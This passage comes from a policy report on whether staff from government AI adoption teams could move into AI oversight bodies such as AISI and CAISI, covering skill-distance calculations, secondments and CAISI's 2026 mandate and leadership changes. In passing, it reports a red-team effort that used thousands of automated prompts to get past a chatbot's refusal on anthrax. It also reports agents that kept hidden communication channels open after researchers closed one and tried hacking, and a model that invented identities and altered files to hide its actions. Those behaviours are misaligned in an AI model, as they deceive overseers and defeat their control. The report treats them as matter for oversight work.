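Kratsios treats the two problems as one, telling the House committee that recruiting talented people for temporary service "does require resources". A bigger budget would pay for more posts, and also for bonuses, recruiters and computing power, which would make jobs at the centre easier to fill. CAISI would still be weak if the companies or the White House ignored its results, however many testers it had.

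### New people in government

Supporters of adoption programmes argue that the programmes enlarge the pool of public-sector technologists instead of dividing it. Only 7% of federal employees are under 30, and Scott Kupor, OPM's director, wants Tech Force to attract young people who would not have considered a government career. i.AI's *About us* says that most of its staff came from outside the civil service. OPM has kept adding companies that will nominate employees for temporary service, including Cisco and Scale AI, according to FedScoop's *Cisco, Scale AI among new batch of Tech Force partners*.

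This evidence shows that adoption teams don't hire mainly from existing oversight staff. It is weaker evidence on whether they hire people who would otherwise have joined oversight bodies, because AISI and CAISI also recruit from companies and universities. Someone who left a start-up for i.AI was new to government but might otherwise have joined AISI.

The argument is stronger for candidates whom an adoption programme finds but doesn't place. In an earlier federal scheme, the Presidential Management Fellows, OPM also vetted applicants centrally and left agencies to hire them. About half of the finalists in its last ten years didn't get a federal job. If Tech Force leaves even a much smaller share unplaced, CAISI could approach people who have already passed a technical test and said they want to work for the government. It would still need to check whether they could examine models.

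Staff cuts have almost certainly done more than Tech Force to shrink the supply of experienced technologists in government. Federal News Network puts the net loss of federal technology experts under the Trump administration at about 16,700 by June 2026. Tech Force's 500 engineers equal 3% of that loss. Some of those who left may apply to oversight bodies, but CAISI can no longer borrow them from another agency for a few months when a new model needs testing.

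## Judging whether adoption skills carry over to oversight

How much an engineer borrowed from an adoption team can help an oversight body depends largely on the post. Someone who builds software for a ministry could probably start building test software for AISI within weeks, but would need years of study to judge a virology protocol. To estimate how many adoption staff could help in an emergency, an analyst has to compare the skills that particular posts need.

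### Comparing the skills

The table pairs the main skills for overseeing catastrophic risk with the closest experience from adoption work. The last column is a judgement based mostly on requirements in job adverts, because nobody seems to have measured how long retraining takes.

| Oversight skill | Closest adoption experience | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Designing dangerous-capability evaluations | Testing a tool for a set use | After training |
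| Drawing out a model's full ability | Adapting a model until a product works | After training |
| Biological and chemical knowledge | None | No |
| Cyber knowledge | Protecting government networks | Mostly at once, but only for security staff |
| Judging a developer's safety case | Buying from suppliers | After long training |
| Investigating incidents | Responding to security breaches | Partly at once |
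| Handling secrets | Defence work and other cleared posts | At once, up to the clearance already held |

Oversight bodies also need ordinary software and data skills, and these transfer most easily. The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Senior Software Engineer, Chem-Bio* will build the shared systems on which biology and chemistry researchers run their experiments. AISI wants someone who writes reliable Python, knows cloud computing and is familiar with the software around language models. Experience in computational biology or a research environment is optional. Engineers at i.AI already work in Python on Amazon's cloud. AI engineers at the Ministry of Justice build databases, data pipelines and language-model tools for courts, prisons and probation, which is also good preparation.

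Some of the tools are the same. i.AI's *Applied AI Engineer* names Inspect, the evaluation software that AISI built and released for anyone to use, among the frameworks it lists. An i.AI engineer who joined AISI might therefore already know how to set up and run a test, but deciding what to test would be harder.

When i.AI tests Consult, a senior policy adviser can say what the right answer was. Evaluators have no such answer key for biological weapons, so they test safer tasks and must show that these are fair substitutes. For its *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* post, the AI Security Institute wants a researcher who can choose suitable controls and recognise when people have read too much or too little into a result. The recruit will also use published experiments, and sometimes outside laboratories, to check whether success on a computer predicts success in the laboratory.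 i.AI looks for engineers who have built benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with scored answers), and those engineers are probably the easiest to retrain as evaluators.

Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability, and *Expression of Interest* lists it among the tasks of AISI's chemistry and biology team. It uses many of the same methods as product development, such as rewriting instructions, giving the model tools and sometimes training it further. But a product team can stop once the tool is good enough, while an evaluator has to keep going until a low score is more likely to reflect the model's limits than the tester's lack of skill.

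Evaluators also try to get past a model's safeguards. The Star described four AISI specialists trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. After it refused their direct requests, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it complied. Few adoption engineers would need to do this. If a model refused a request, a Consult engineer would normally reword it or switch models.

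Adoption work teaches almost no biology or chemistry. AISI's team in that field includes virologists and bacteriologists, and the researcher it advertised for must already have worked directly with biological AI models, such as those that design proteins. If the government needed more biologists quickly, it would do better to recruit from its own laboratories than from its AI adoption teams. AISI counts experience at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) or the UK Health Security Agency as an advantage.

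Security staff who work on adoption have more of the skills that oversight needs. US Tech Force requires its cybersecurity specialists to be able to detect threats, assess vulnerabilities and respond to incidents, and tests them on coding and security analysis. AISI's cyber team builds simulated networks for models to attack, so it needs people who understand how an intrusion unfolds. Tech Force's specialists mainly defend, and might need practice in thinking like an attacker.

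The same specialists could do part of an incident investigation. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI* reports that OpenAI found a group of its agents leaving one another messages in an internal database during security tests. Researchers closed that channel, the agents found another, and one later tried to hack a different company. A security specialist could trace which systems the agent reached and how, but it takes someone who studies model behaviour to work out why the agents began to cooperate and whether they would do it again.

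A safety case is a developer's argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough to use or release. Government buyers get some practice questioning companies' claims, and Tech Force's software engineers evaluate vendors' products. But a buyer can ask for a trial on the department's own data, which will usually show whether the claims are true. Someone reading a safety case may have to decide whether a test that found no dangerous ability would have found one if it existed. That takes experience designing such tests, so an adoption engineer would probably acquire this skill last.

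Handling secrets requires security clearance as well as good habits. i.AI's engineers need Security Check (SC) clearance, which is also the starting level for AISI's technical staff. But i.AI normally expects recruits to have lived in Britain for two of the past five years, while AISI expects all five. AISI's biology researcher must also pass Developed Vetting, for which applicants typically need around ten years' residence. Its software engineer post is open only to British nationals. Some i.AI engineers with the right skills would therefore be ineligible for AISI posts.

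Knowing how government works transfers well, particularly for managers. The AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* works with officials elsewhere in government and keeps research on schedule. The manager must be able to follow technical arguments about frontier AI but need not be a machine-learning researcher. For the matching job in chemistry and biology, the institute lists defence and intelligence research among its preferred backgrounds, alongside AI laboratories and biotechnology start-ups. A manager from a defence AI programme could be a strong candidate for either job.

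### Measuring the distance between two jobs

Labour economists can measure how different two jobs are. Gathmann and Schönberg (2010) argued in *How general is human capital?* that people carry skills from one occupation to another to the extent that the two involve the same tasks. A carpenter who becomes a cabinet maker keeps most of his skills, many more than if he became a baker.

They set out the details in a draft, *How General is Human Capital?* (Gathmann and Schönberg, 2008). German surveys had asked about 30,000 employees at a time which of 19 tasks they performed, from repairing machines to teaching. For each occupation, the economists took the share of workers who did each task, which gave them a list of 19 numbers. They compared two lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the numbers are in the same proportions and 0 if the occupations share no tasks. The distance is one minus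 the similarity:

distance = 1 − (sum of the products of the two jobs' scores) ÷ (length of the first list × length of the second)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared scores. The average distance between German occupations was 0.24. Printers and paper-mill workers were almost identical, with a distance of 0.002. The largest distance was 0.93, between bankers and unskilled construction workers.

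The measure seems to capture real similarity between occupations. Workers moved to similar occupations far more often than they would have by chance. Those who lost their jobs and found work in a similar occupation took a pay cut of about 12%, and the cut was almost three times as large for those who had to move to a very distant one.

No survey covers the tasks of government AI staff, but an analyst can score the tasks in job adverts instead. The scores here run from 0 for a task that is absent or optional to 3 for one that is central to the job.

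| Task | i.AI applied AI engineer | Tech Force cybersecurity specialist | AISI biology researcher | AISI software engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building and maintaining software | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Adapting or running AI models | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Designing tests and experiments | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Knowledge of biological, chemical or cyber threats | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Fitting systems to users' needs | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
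| Briefing decision-makers | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Sum of squared scores | 32 | 19 | 32 | 18 |

To compare the i.AI engineer with the biology researcher, the analyst multiplies their scores task by task and adds up the results: 3 + 9 + 6 + 0 + 0 + 2 = 20. Each list of scores has a length of √32, so the product of the two lengths is 32. The similarity is 20 ÷ 32, or about 0.63, and the distance is about 0.38. The analyst compares the other pairs the same way.

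| Pair of jobs | Sum of products | Lengths multiplied | Similarity | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i.AI engineer and AISI software engineer | 9 + 6 + 2 + 0 + 6 + 0 = 23 | 24.0 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Cybersecurity specialist and AISI biology researcher | 1 + 0 + 3 + 9 + 0 + 4 = 17 | 24.7 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| i.AI engineer and AISI biology researcher | 3 + 9 + 6 + 0 + 0 + 2 = 20 | 32.0 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
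| i.AI engineer and cybersecurity specialist | 3 + 0 + 2 + 0 + 6 + 2 = 13 | 24.7 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| AISI software engineer and AISI biology researcher | 3 + 6 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 12 | 24.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cybersecurity specialist and AISI software engineer | 3 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 4 + 0 = 8 | 18.5 | 0.43 | 0.57 |

On these scores, an i.AI engineer's job is almost the same as the AISI software engineer's. AISI's software engineer and biology researcher are in the same team, but their jobs differ more than the i.AI engineer's and the biology researcher's do. Whether adoption staff could do oversight work therefore depends on the post. If AISI needed to run many more tests, i.AI could lend it engineers to build the systems, but it could hardly supply anyone to decide what the results mean for biological weapons.

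### What the distance leaves out

A single disputed score can change the answer. AISI wants its biology researcher to write robust Python, so another analyst might score that job 2 for software instead of 1, which would reduce its distance from the i.AI engineer job from 0.38 to 0.31.

The choice of tasks matters even more. The cybersecurity specialist appears close to the biology researcher only because the table has one row for knowledge of threats and both score 3 on it, though one knows about network intrusions and the other about proteins. Splitting the row into cyber threats and biological or chemical threats raises the distance between them from 0.31 to 0.68. The i.AI engineer's distances don't change, since that job scores 0 on both rows. Gathmann and Schönberg noted a similar weakness in their formula, which treats every pair of different tasks as equally dissimilar. They got much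 the same results when they repeated the analysis with three broad groups of tasks, but broader groups would make the problem worse here.

The formula also averages across tasks, so strength in one can hide a complete lack of another. The economists assumed that the share of task skills a worker keeps falls in proportion to the distance of the move. By that rule, an i.AI engineer who became a biology researcher at AISI would keep roughly 60% of their task skills. That might be a fair estimate, but AISI wouldn't hire an engineer with no biology, because they couldn't do the job. An analyst should therefore check the essential requirements first and calculate distances only for people who meet them.

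Cosine similarity compares the proportions between scores and ignores their levels, so a trainee who scores 1 on every task and an expert who scores 3 on every task are at a distance of zero. The distance is also the same in both directions, although moving from AISI to i.AI is probably easier than the reverse. For example, a biology researcher who trains models and writes good Python could build a tool for sorting letters.

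The scores don't measure working habits. The Department of War's *Build with us*, a recruitment page for the Pentagon's AI office, is aimed at builders who care about "shipped capability, not policy decks". AISI promises researchers freedom from "product pressure". An engineer who enjoys finishing products might be unhappy in a job where a month's work can end with the discovery that a test was badly designed.

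Gathmann and Schönberg followed men in West Germany between 1975 and 2001 and had no data on civil servants. They found that task distance mattered for the pay of people who changed jobs in the private economy. Government pay depends heavily on grade, so it would show much less about whether a transferred engineer was good at the new job.

### Where oversight staff have come from

The careers of people who already work in oversight are another test of how well the skills transfer, and those careers were mostly in laboratories and universities. According to the AI Security Institute (AISI), its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jade Leung ran OpenAI's governance team before she became AISI's chief technology officer. Xander Davies, who leads the team that tried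 to get the anthrax recipe, is a computer scientist who joined AISI after Harvard.

The best-known recruit from a government AI post is Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. He became AISI's interim director in September 2025, according to Transformer. Chief AI officers normally spend much of their time on their own agency's use of AI, so this is probably a move from adoption to oversight, though GCHQ also studies how hostile states use technology. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were AISI's directors by the end of November 2026, according to their signatures on the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

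Beaumont's career shows that someone from an intelligence agency can lead an oversight body. It is weak evidence that an adoption engineer can test models, because directors mostly manage people, set priorities and deal with ministers. At GCHQ he would also have gained years of experience with secrets and cyber threats, which most i.AI engineers lack. The Star reports that AISI draws other staff from the intelligence agencies, but doesn't specify whether any of them had built or run AI systems there.

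The American centre has also had three leaders who are not known for work in a government digital team. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, had served in the Energy Department, and that Fall's successor, acting director Arvind Raman, had been dean of engineering at Purdue University.

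There doesn't seem to be a documented case of an i.AI or Tech Force engineer going on to test frontier models for AISI, CAISI or the EU AI Office. The evidence is especially thin for the AI Office, because its job adverts don't show where its recruits worked before. The lack of known cases doesn't prove that such moves are rare. Oversight bodies publish the careers of their leaders but seldom those of junior engineers, who are the most likely to move. Tech Force's first recruits started only in spring 2026, on two-year terms, so few could have moved yet.

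Expertise also moves from oversight into the rest of government. In September 2026 Leung became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Moves like hers don't add testers, but they can give officials who plan how to use AI an adviser who knows what testers find.

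### Does using AI prepare someone to oversee it?

One argument for counting adoption staff as a reserve for oversight is that nobody can oversee a technology they have never used. People who run AI tools in a ministry learn how models fail to follow instructions, produce false information and behave differently after an update, and what suppliers leave out of their demonstrations. An official who has only read about models may trust a good test score too much or be too alarmed by a strange answer.

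Oversight bodies seem to partly agree. AISI looks for programme managers willing to use AI tools in their daily work. When CAISI invited experts to join it in December 2025, its examples of the work included field tests of how people interact with AI systems in real workflows. An engineer from an adoption team would be well suited to those tests, although the tests contribute little to controlling catastrophic risk.

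Everyday use shows ordinary failures, while oversight of catastrophic risk concerns rare and severe ones. Consult sorted more than 50,000 replies in its largest trial. If each reply was a separate request and the model did something seriously wrong once in every 100,000 requests on average, the chance of seeing no such failure in the whole trial would be about 61%. The engineers could reasonably conclude that the tool worked, but they would know almost nothing about a fault that might appear regularly across millions of users.

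The main problem is that people who use a model to sort letters don't ask it for help with weapons or give it a reason to break into anything, and using it more wouldn't change that. Eastern Eye reports that AISI's researchers remove many of the restrictions on public versions of models and give the models difficult tasks. In one test, Anthropic's Mythos tried to install malicious software, invented identities to persuade people to approve its actions, and rewrote files to hide the evidence. Nobody had told it to do these things, and the researchers stopped the test after about an hour. A department that used Mythos to summarise correspondence would have been very unlikely to see any of this.

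Everyday use could become more informative for two reasons. AISI studies whether models can recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. If they can, records of a model's normal work might show behaviour that it avoids in tests, and adoption staff keep those records. Departments are also starting to use AI agents, as the State Department plans to do for its help desk. An agent with access to real systems has more opportunities to do serious damage than a tool that labels replies, so its operators might be the first to notice something alarming.

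Both sides are partly right because they are describing different skills. Using AI makes someone a better judge of claims about ordinary performance, and perhaps a useful source of early warnings, but it doesn't teach them to search for an ability that a developer has tried to suppress or that a model has had no occasion to use. If a government hired 500 more adoption engineers, it would have more people who could learn to do this, but few of the new hires would already know how.

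### Secondment and retraining

Governments can prepare adoption staff for oversight work before they are needed there, either by lending them to an oversight body or by training them in their current jobs. Formal barriers to lending staff are fairly low in Britain. i.AI and AISI both allow for staff on secondment, who remain employed by another organisation while they work there. Pay need not be an obstacle either, since i.AI has advertised engineering posts at up to £145,000, the same as AISI's limit.

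The practical conditions are harder to meet. AISI expects staff to work at least nine days a fortnight, so an engineer couldn't keep a job at i.AI and help AISI one day a week. It also wants people in its London office three days a week, but some of i.AI's engineers are in Bristol and Manchester.

Short staff loans would achieve little because experienced staff have to teach the newcomers. Suppose i.AI lends AISI ten engineers. Each would spend a month learning before doing useful work, and would take up one day a week of an AISI researcher's time for the whole loan.

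| Length of loan | Useful work by the ten engineers | AISI time spent on them | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.8 FTE | 0.3 FTE | 0.5 FTE |
| 6 months | 4.2 FTE | 1.0 FTE | 3.2 FTE |
| 12 months | 9.2 FTE | 2.0 FTE | 7.2 FTE |

The training time and the day a week are assumptions, and both would be larger for engineers who designed tests than for those who only built software. Even so, lending ten people for two months would add only about half a person's annual work and leave i.AI without a sixth of its staff. The same engineers would contribute more on a second loan because they could skip the first month. A government that wants help in an emergency would therefore benefit from lending the same people regularly beforehand.

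Training people within an adoption team is cheaper but develops their skills less. *AI Evaluation Engineer (i.AI)* required a technical background but no experience of evaluating a policy's effects. i.AI promised to teach safety assessment and red teaming, and someone who has learned to attack a ministry's chatbot has begun to learn how to attack a frontier model. The five days a year that i.AI and AISI each allow for learning would cover a short course in red teaming but would be too few to train a virologist.

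AISI has also offered to train engineers on the job. In an advert that a jobs site reposted in 2025, the AI Safety Institute, as it was then named, offered research engineers coaching from a scientist who knew both machine learning and biology. The engineers would build tests of whether models could give laboratory instructions and troubleshooting advice. With this kind of pairing, nobody needs every skill, but the number of engineers an oversight body can take on depends on how many such scientists it has. Teaching evaluation methods to a government biologist might also be quicker than teaching biology to an engineer.

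In the United States, Tech Force could offer this training to recruits who are already in government. US Tech Force lists leadership training, coding courses and meetings with technology executives as part of the fellowship, but not model evaluation. A course on dangerous-capability evaluations would reach hundreds of engineers at once, and those who did well could spend part of their term at CAISI. Agencies can extend the two-year terms to four years, according to US Tech Force, so an engineer could spend two years on adoption and a few months in training, and still have more than a year to test models.

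Recruits who might help with classified tests would need to begin security vetting well before they move to oversight roles, because a clearance can take six months or more and a new model may be on sale by then.

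## Checking what oversight staff are asked to do

A headcount overstates oversight if staff spend much of their time on other work, or if their findings never reach anyone who can act on them. Both problems could affect CAISI, which has an estimated 22 to 43 staff. The Commerce Department widened CAISI's duties in 2025, and in June 2026 White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

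### A mandate with several purposes

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute and gave it a new list of tasks. According to the Commerce Department, the centre would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that might threaten national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. This is oversight work, although the list doesn't include loss of control over AI systems, which is harder to demonstrate. The centre would also help write voluntary standards, track international competition in AI and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

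Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, reported the view that the institute's core mission was continuing under a new name. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. The task list partly supports both views, because it still includes testing for dangerous capabilities, but as one duty among several.

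By March 2026 the centre's stated aims had moved further from oversight. NIST (2026) listed five: to support the spread and adoption of AI throughout the American economy, encourage the use of American AI abroad, track competition with China, support the secure deployment of American AI, and protect it from adversaries. None refers directly to examining American models for dangers to the public. Promoting AI in private business doesn't count as adoption work here because the government isn't the user, so time spent on it falls outside all three classes.

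But the order of a list is weak evidence of how staff spend their time. In the same presentation, NIST described tests of models' cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, a system that automatically searches for ways to hijack AI agents, and research on how agents cheat in tests. The centre also led a taskforce on national-security risks whose members included the NSA, the Pentagon and the Energy Department.

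The centre's loan from the Technology Modernization Fund also had mixed purposes. According to the fund's *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future*, two of them were to evaluate models' "dual-use capabilities", which have both useful and harmful applications, and to make AI adoption across the federal government secure and effective. The first is oversight, and the second is mostly assurance.

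This mixture predates the Trump administration. The loan began in July 2024, under President Biden, and GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) quotes NIST's director at the time, Laurie Locascio, as saying it would speed up testing and help agencies deploy AI safely. The fund has since put more emphasis on adoption, and its July 2026 call for proposals sought projects that would accelerate agencies' use of AI (Technology Modernization Fund, 2026). The loan's published purposes give no breakdown of how the centre should divide the money, so they can't show how much of it paid for oversight.

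### Leadership and publication in 2026

Accounts differ on the removal of Collin Burns, who directed the centre for four days in April. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, says the White House abruptly asked him to resign, and that some officials attributed this to the White House's feud with Anthropic, his former employer. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports a milder account from the Commerce Department, which said Burns had not finished joining when it chose Chris Fall instead. Around the same time, CNA reports, Lutnick invited two White House officials, science director Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre.

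On 5 May the centre announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that staff could test what a model was able to do as well as what its safeguards allowed. These evaluations are the clearest public evidence that the centre's staff were doing oversight. But White House officials told the centre to remove the announcement while they finished an executive order on frontier models, according to Hindustan Times.

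President Trump signed the order on 2 June. Within about a week, Cairncross and other officials had told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. Staff kept testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials were annoyed with Cairncross because they thought the order gave a new group work the centre already did.

Members of both parties objected. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, argued that the centre's published work on security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, helped American businesses avoid unsafe products (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick asking him to justify the change of directors, the removal of the testing agreements and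 the block on reports. In the same letter he complained that the centre no longer published findings on propaganda in Chinese models, although Trump's AI Action Plan had called for that work (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026).

Khanna's letter also shows that the halt was incomplete. In July the centre and AISI published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The administration may have been more willing to publish criticism of a Chinese model than of an American one, but one report isn't enough evidence to establish that.

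Fall resigned that month. A Commerce official told Axios that his appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to announce a successor within weeks. In November the centre still had only an acting director.

### Closer to the White House

In early October, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI and keep America in the lead. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* names Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as its head. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, the director of OPM. None of the four comes from CAISSI, and two lead organisations with large adoption programmes. Kupor's agency runs Tech Force, and the Pentagon's Super Intelligence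 Office belongs to the research and engineering arm that Michael leads.

About a week later, the White House's plan to move three senior CAISSI officials became public. According to CNA, they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, and a White House official blamed the move on coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials said that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News.

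Critics of the arrangement worry that political appointees could alter or suppress findings about cyberattacks or biological weapons to please the technology industry. They have a precedent in the halt to publication, which Cairncross helped impose. He was then to become one of the two people supervising the centre's senior staff. Secrecy has also spread beyond the centre. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration withheld key documents about voluntary testing, despite a September agreement with a non-profit that had sued for information.

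Others think that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Their best evidence is how little the centre influenced decisions while it answered only to Commerce. In June the department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The centre seems to have tested a model days before the model went offline, but Transformer reports that the results apparently had little effect. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had more say. Staff who work alongside such officials might be able to get them to read test results.

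If the centre has gained influence, its budget should grow and officials should start citing its tests in their decisions. If it has lost independence, its findings will rarely appear in public, especially when they are awkward for the administration. By early November, the centre had neither received a larger annual budget nor resumed regular publication. This favours the critics' reading, but the arrangement was only weeks old.

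Oversight staff's duties may also change quickly. In November the White House replaced Cairncross with Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. It isn't clear whether she will take over his role at CAISSI. If she does, she will help supervise the testing of companies that may want to sell to the Pentagon, whose technology she was recently responsible for.

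### What a government can learn as a customer

Headcounts may also leave out some oversight, because adoption staff who buy AI can put pressure on developers. A department can refuse to sign a contract until the supplier accepts tests on the department's own data, agrees to report security breaches and promises notice before changing a model. It can also cancel the contract if the supplier breaks these terms. The government has no such penalty under voluntary testing, and PYMNTS's *Trump AI Adviser Sriram Krishan Departs* (2026) reports that the White House ruled out reading the June order as a licensing requirement.

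Developers' testing agreements with CAISI give its staff access that customers seldom get. According to NIST, the agreements can waive the terms of service so that staff can try to break a model's safeguards.

| What the government wants to know | As a customer | Under a testing agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model do a department's task well? | Yes, through a trial | Only by chance |
| Has the supplier changed the model? | Yes, if the contract requires notice | Perhaps |
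| What can the model do without its safeguards? | Rarely | Often |
| What can an unreleased model do? | Rarely | Sometimes |
| How does the developer use its models internally? | No | Only if the company agrees to tell |

Government buyers can improve the AI products their government uses, which is assurance, but they learn little about the dangers the same models pose when others use them. A contract officer who spends a tenth of the year negotiating safety conditions adds at most 0.1 FTE of assurance work. That time would count as oversight only if the conditions protected the general public, for example by requiring the company to fix a dangerous fault for all its customers.

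A customer may also want a developer to loosen its limits. The Pentagon asked for unrestricted use of Anthropic's technology, and Anthropic declined. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, then declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security", Mitchell reports. The Pentagon used its power as a customer against a developer's restrictions, and hiring more buyers would have added to that pressure. A defence official could still reasonably argue that a supplier shouldn't decide how the armed forces use what they buy.

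Hegseth's penalty could discourage agencies from using Anthropic's products, but it did nothing to make the models safer for anyone else. It may not have ended the government's own reliance on them either. According to Mitchell, Axios reported in April that the NSA, part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had given to only about 40 organisations because of its hacking ability. *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026) reported that Wiles was due to discuss Mythos that month with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) says Bessent's concern about the model's effect on the financial sector helped reopen talks with the company.

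When Anthropic's models went offline in June, a White House official said the Pentagon dispute was completely unrelated, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Even if that is right, the government was by then Anthropic's customer, its opponent in a contract dispute and the authority restricting its exports. The NSA has a similar conflict. Trump's June order gave the agency a part in deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". The order also let the NSA's director decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers, according to the Office of Senator Ted Budd. Using a model helps an agency understand it, but an agency that values the model's hacking ability has less reason to want that ability reduced or made public.

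The dispute may have damaged the oversight body too. If officials were right that the feud led to Burns's removal, the centre lost its director over a disagreement about terms of use. An analyst judging an oversight team should therefore check whether its superiors also buy from the companies it examines.

### Estimating the time spent on oversight

Published outputs give a rough estimate of how staff divide their time. The method has four steps:

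1. List everything the body published or organised over a fixed period.
2. Sort the items with the same questions used for job adverts: whose system the staff examined, for whom, and what could follow.
3. Estimate the staff-months each item took.
4. Divide the months spent on oversight by the total.

NIST's March 2026 presentation covers nine pieces of work by the centre. Four are studies of models: an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, a report on the political narratives they repeat, work on hijacked agents and research on agents that cheat. Three are guidelines, one each on automated evaluations, statistics and monitoring after release. The last two are a request for comments on agent security, which drew about 400 replies, and roundtables on barriers to AI adoption in health care, finance and education.

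Four of the nine items, or 44%, are oversight. But the items differ in size, so the table weights them by staff-months, using two invented sets of figures to show how much the oversight share depends on the weights.

| Type of output | Items | Months each, if studies take longer | Months each, if guidelines take longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies of models | 4 | 12 | 6 |
| Guidelines | 3 | 6 | 12 |
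| Comments and roundtables | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Total months | | 72 | 66 |
| Oversight share | | 67% | 36% |

Applying these shares to a staff of 22 to 43 gives the equivalent of 8 to 29 people working on oversight. Leaving out the report on political narratives, which has little to do with catastrophic risk, would lower the shares to 50% and 27%.

The list also omits most of the 40 or more evaluations that the centre had completed by May 2026. These allow a second estimate. If the centre had 22 to 43 staff throughout its first 30 months, they worked 660 to 1,290 staff-months. At three staff-months each, 40 evaluations would have taken 9% to 18% of that time. At ten each, they would have taken 31% to 61%. The centre probably had fewer people at the start, which would raise both ranges. The two estimates overlap and shouldn't be added together, since some of the evaluations may have led to published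 studies.

The first method stops working after June 2026. Suppose a centre spends half its time assessing models and half writing guidelines. If it stops publishing the assessments, its public record will show no oversight, even though its staff are doing the same work. If the staff then stop testing models and write briefings for the White House instead, the record will look the same. An analyst can still cite the earlier share, but only for the period before publication stopped.

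Developers' safety documents are patchier evidence. They sometimes credit outside testers, and Transformer found that OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by the American centre. However, the centre's agreements allow it to share results with companies confidentially, so it may have found flaws without receiving credit. Congress could get better evidence by asking how many evaluations the centre has finished since June, how many staff-months they took and which officials received the results. The centre could answer without revealing what any test found.

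AISI does better on both checks that a headcount leaves out. Nearly all its research areas concern oversight, and its findings reach developers, the public and other parts of government, including the National Cyber Security Centre. Counting its publications would also understate its work, because it keeps the details of its most sensitive tests secret.

AISI's record suggests that a testing body can work near the head of government and still publish reports, as long as ministers let it. If its reports become rarer or milder under the Cabinet Office, the American critics' worry about political control will apply in Britain too.

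## Forecasting the split

An analyst can forecast the American split by projecting each side separately and then combining the results. The two sides could grow at very different rates, because Congress decides how much CAISI can spend, while federal agencies pay Tech Force recruits out of their own budgets. The summer of 2029 is a sensible date to forecast to, because Congress should have settled the budgets for fiscal 2027 through 2029 by then, probably all while President Trump was in office. A later forecast would depend mostly on who wins the 2028 presidential election.

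### What each proposed budget would buy

Congress's $10 million a year for CAISI is a maximum. The instructions for 2026, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, let NIST spend "up to" that much through the centre. Several larger sums are under discussion. The table converts each into a number of staff, using the two costs per person from today's estimate, $454,000 and $350,000.

| Yearly budget | Origin | Staff it would pay for |
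|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Congress, 2024 to 2026 | 22–29 |
| $20 million | House bill, at the limit set by House appropriators | 44–57 |
| $26 million | IFP's "limited" centre | 57–74 |
| $27 million | President's request for 2027 | 59–77 |
| $84 million | IFP's "equipped" centre | 185–240 |
| $100 million | Draft Great American AI Act | 220–286 |

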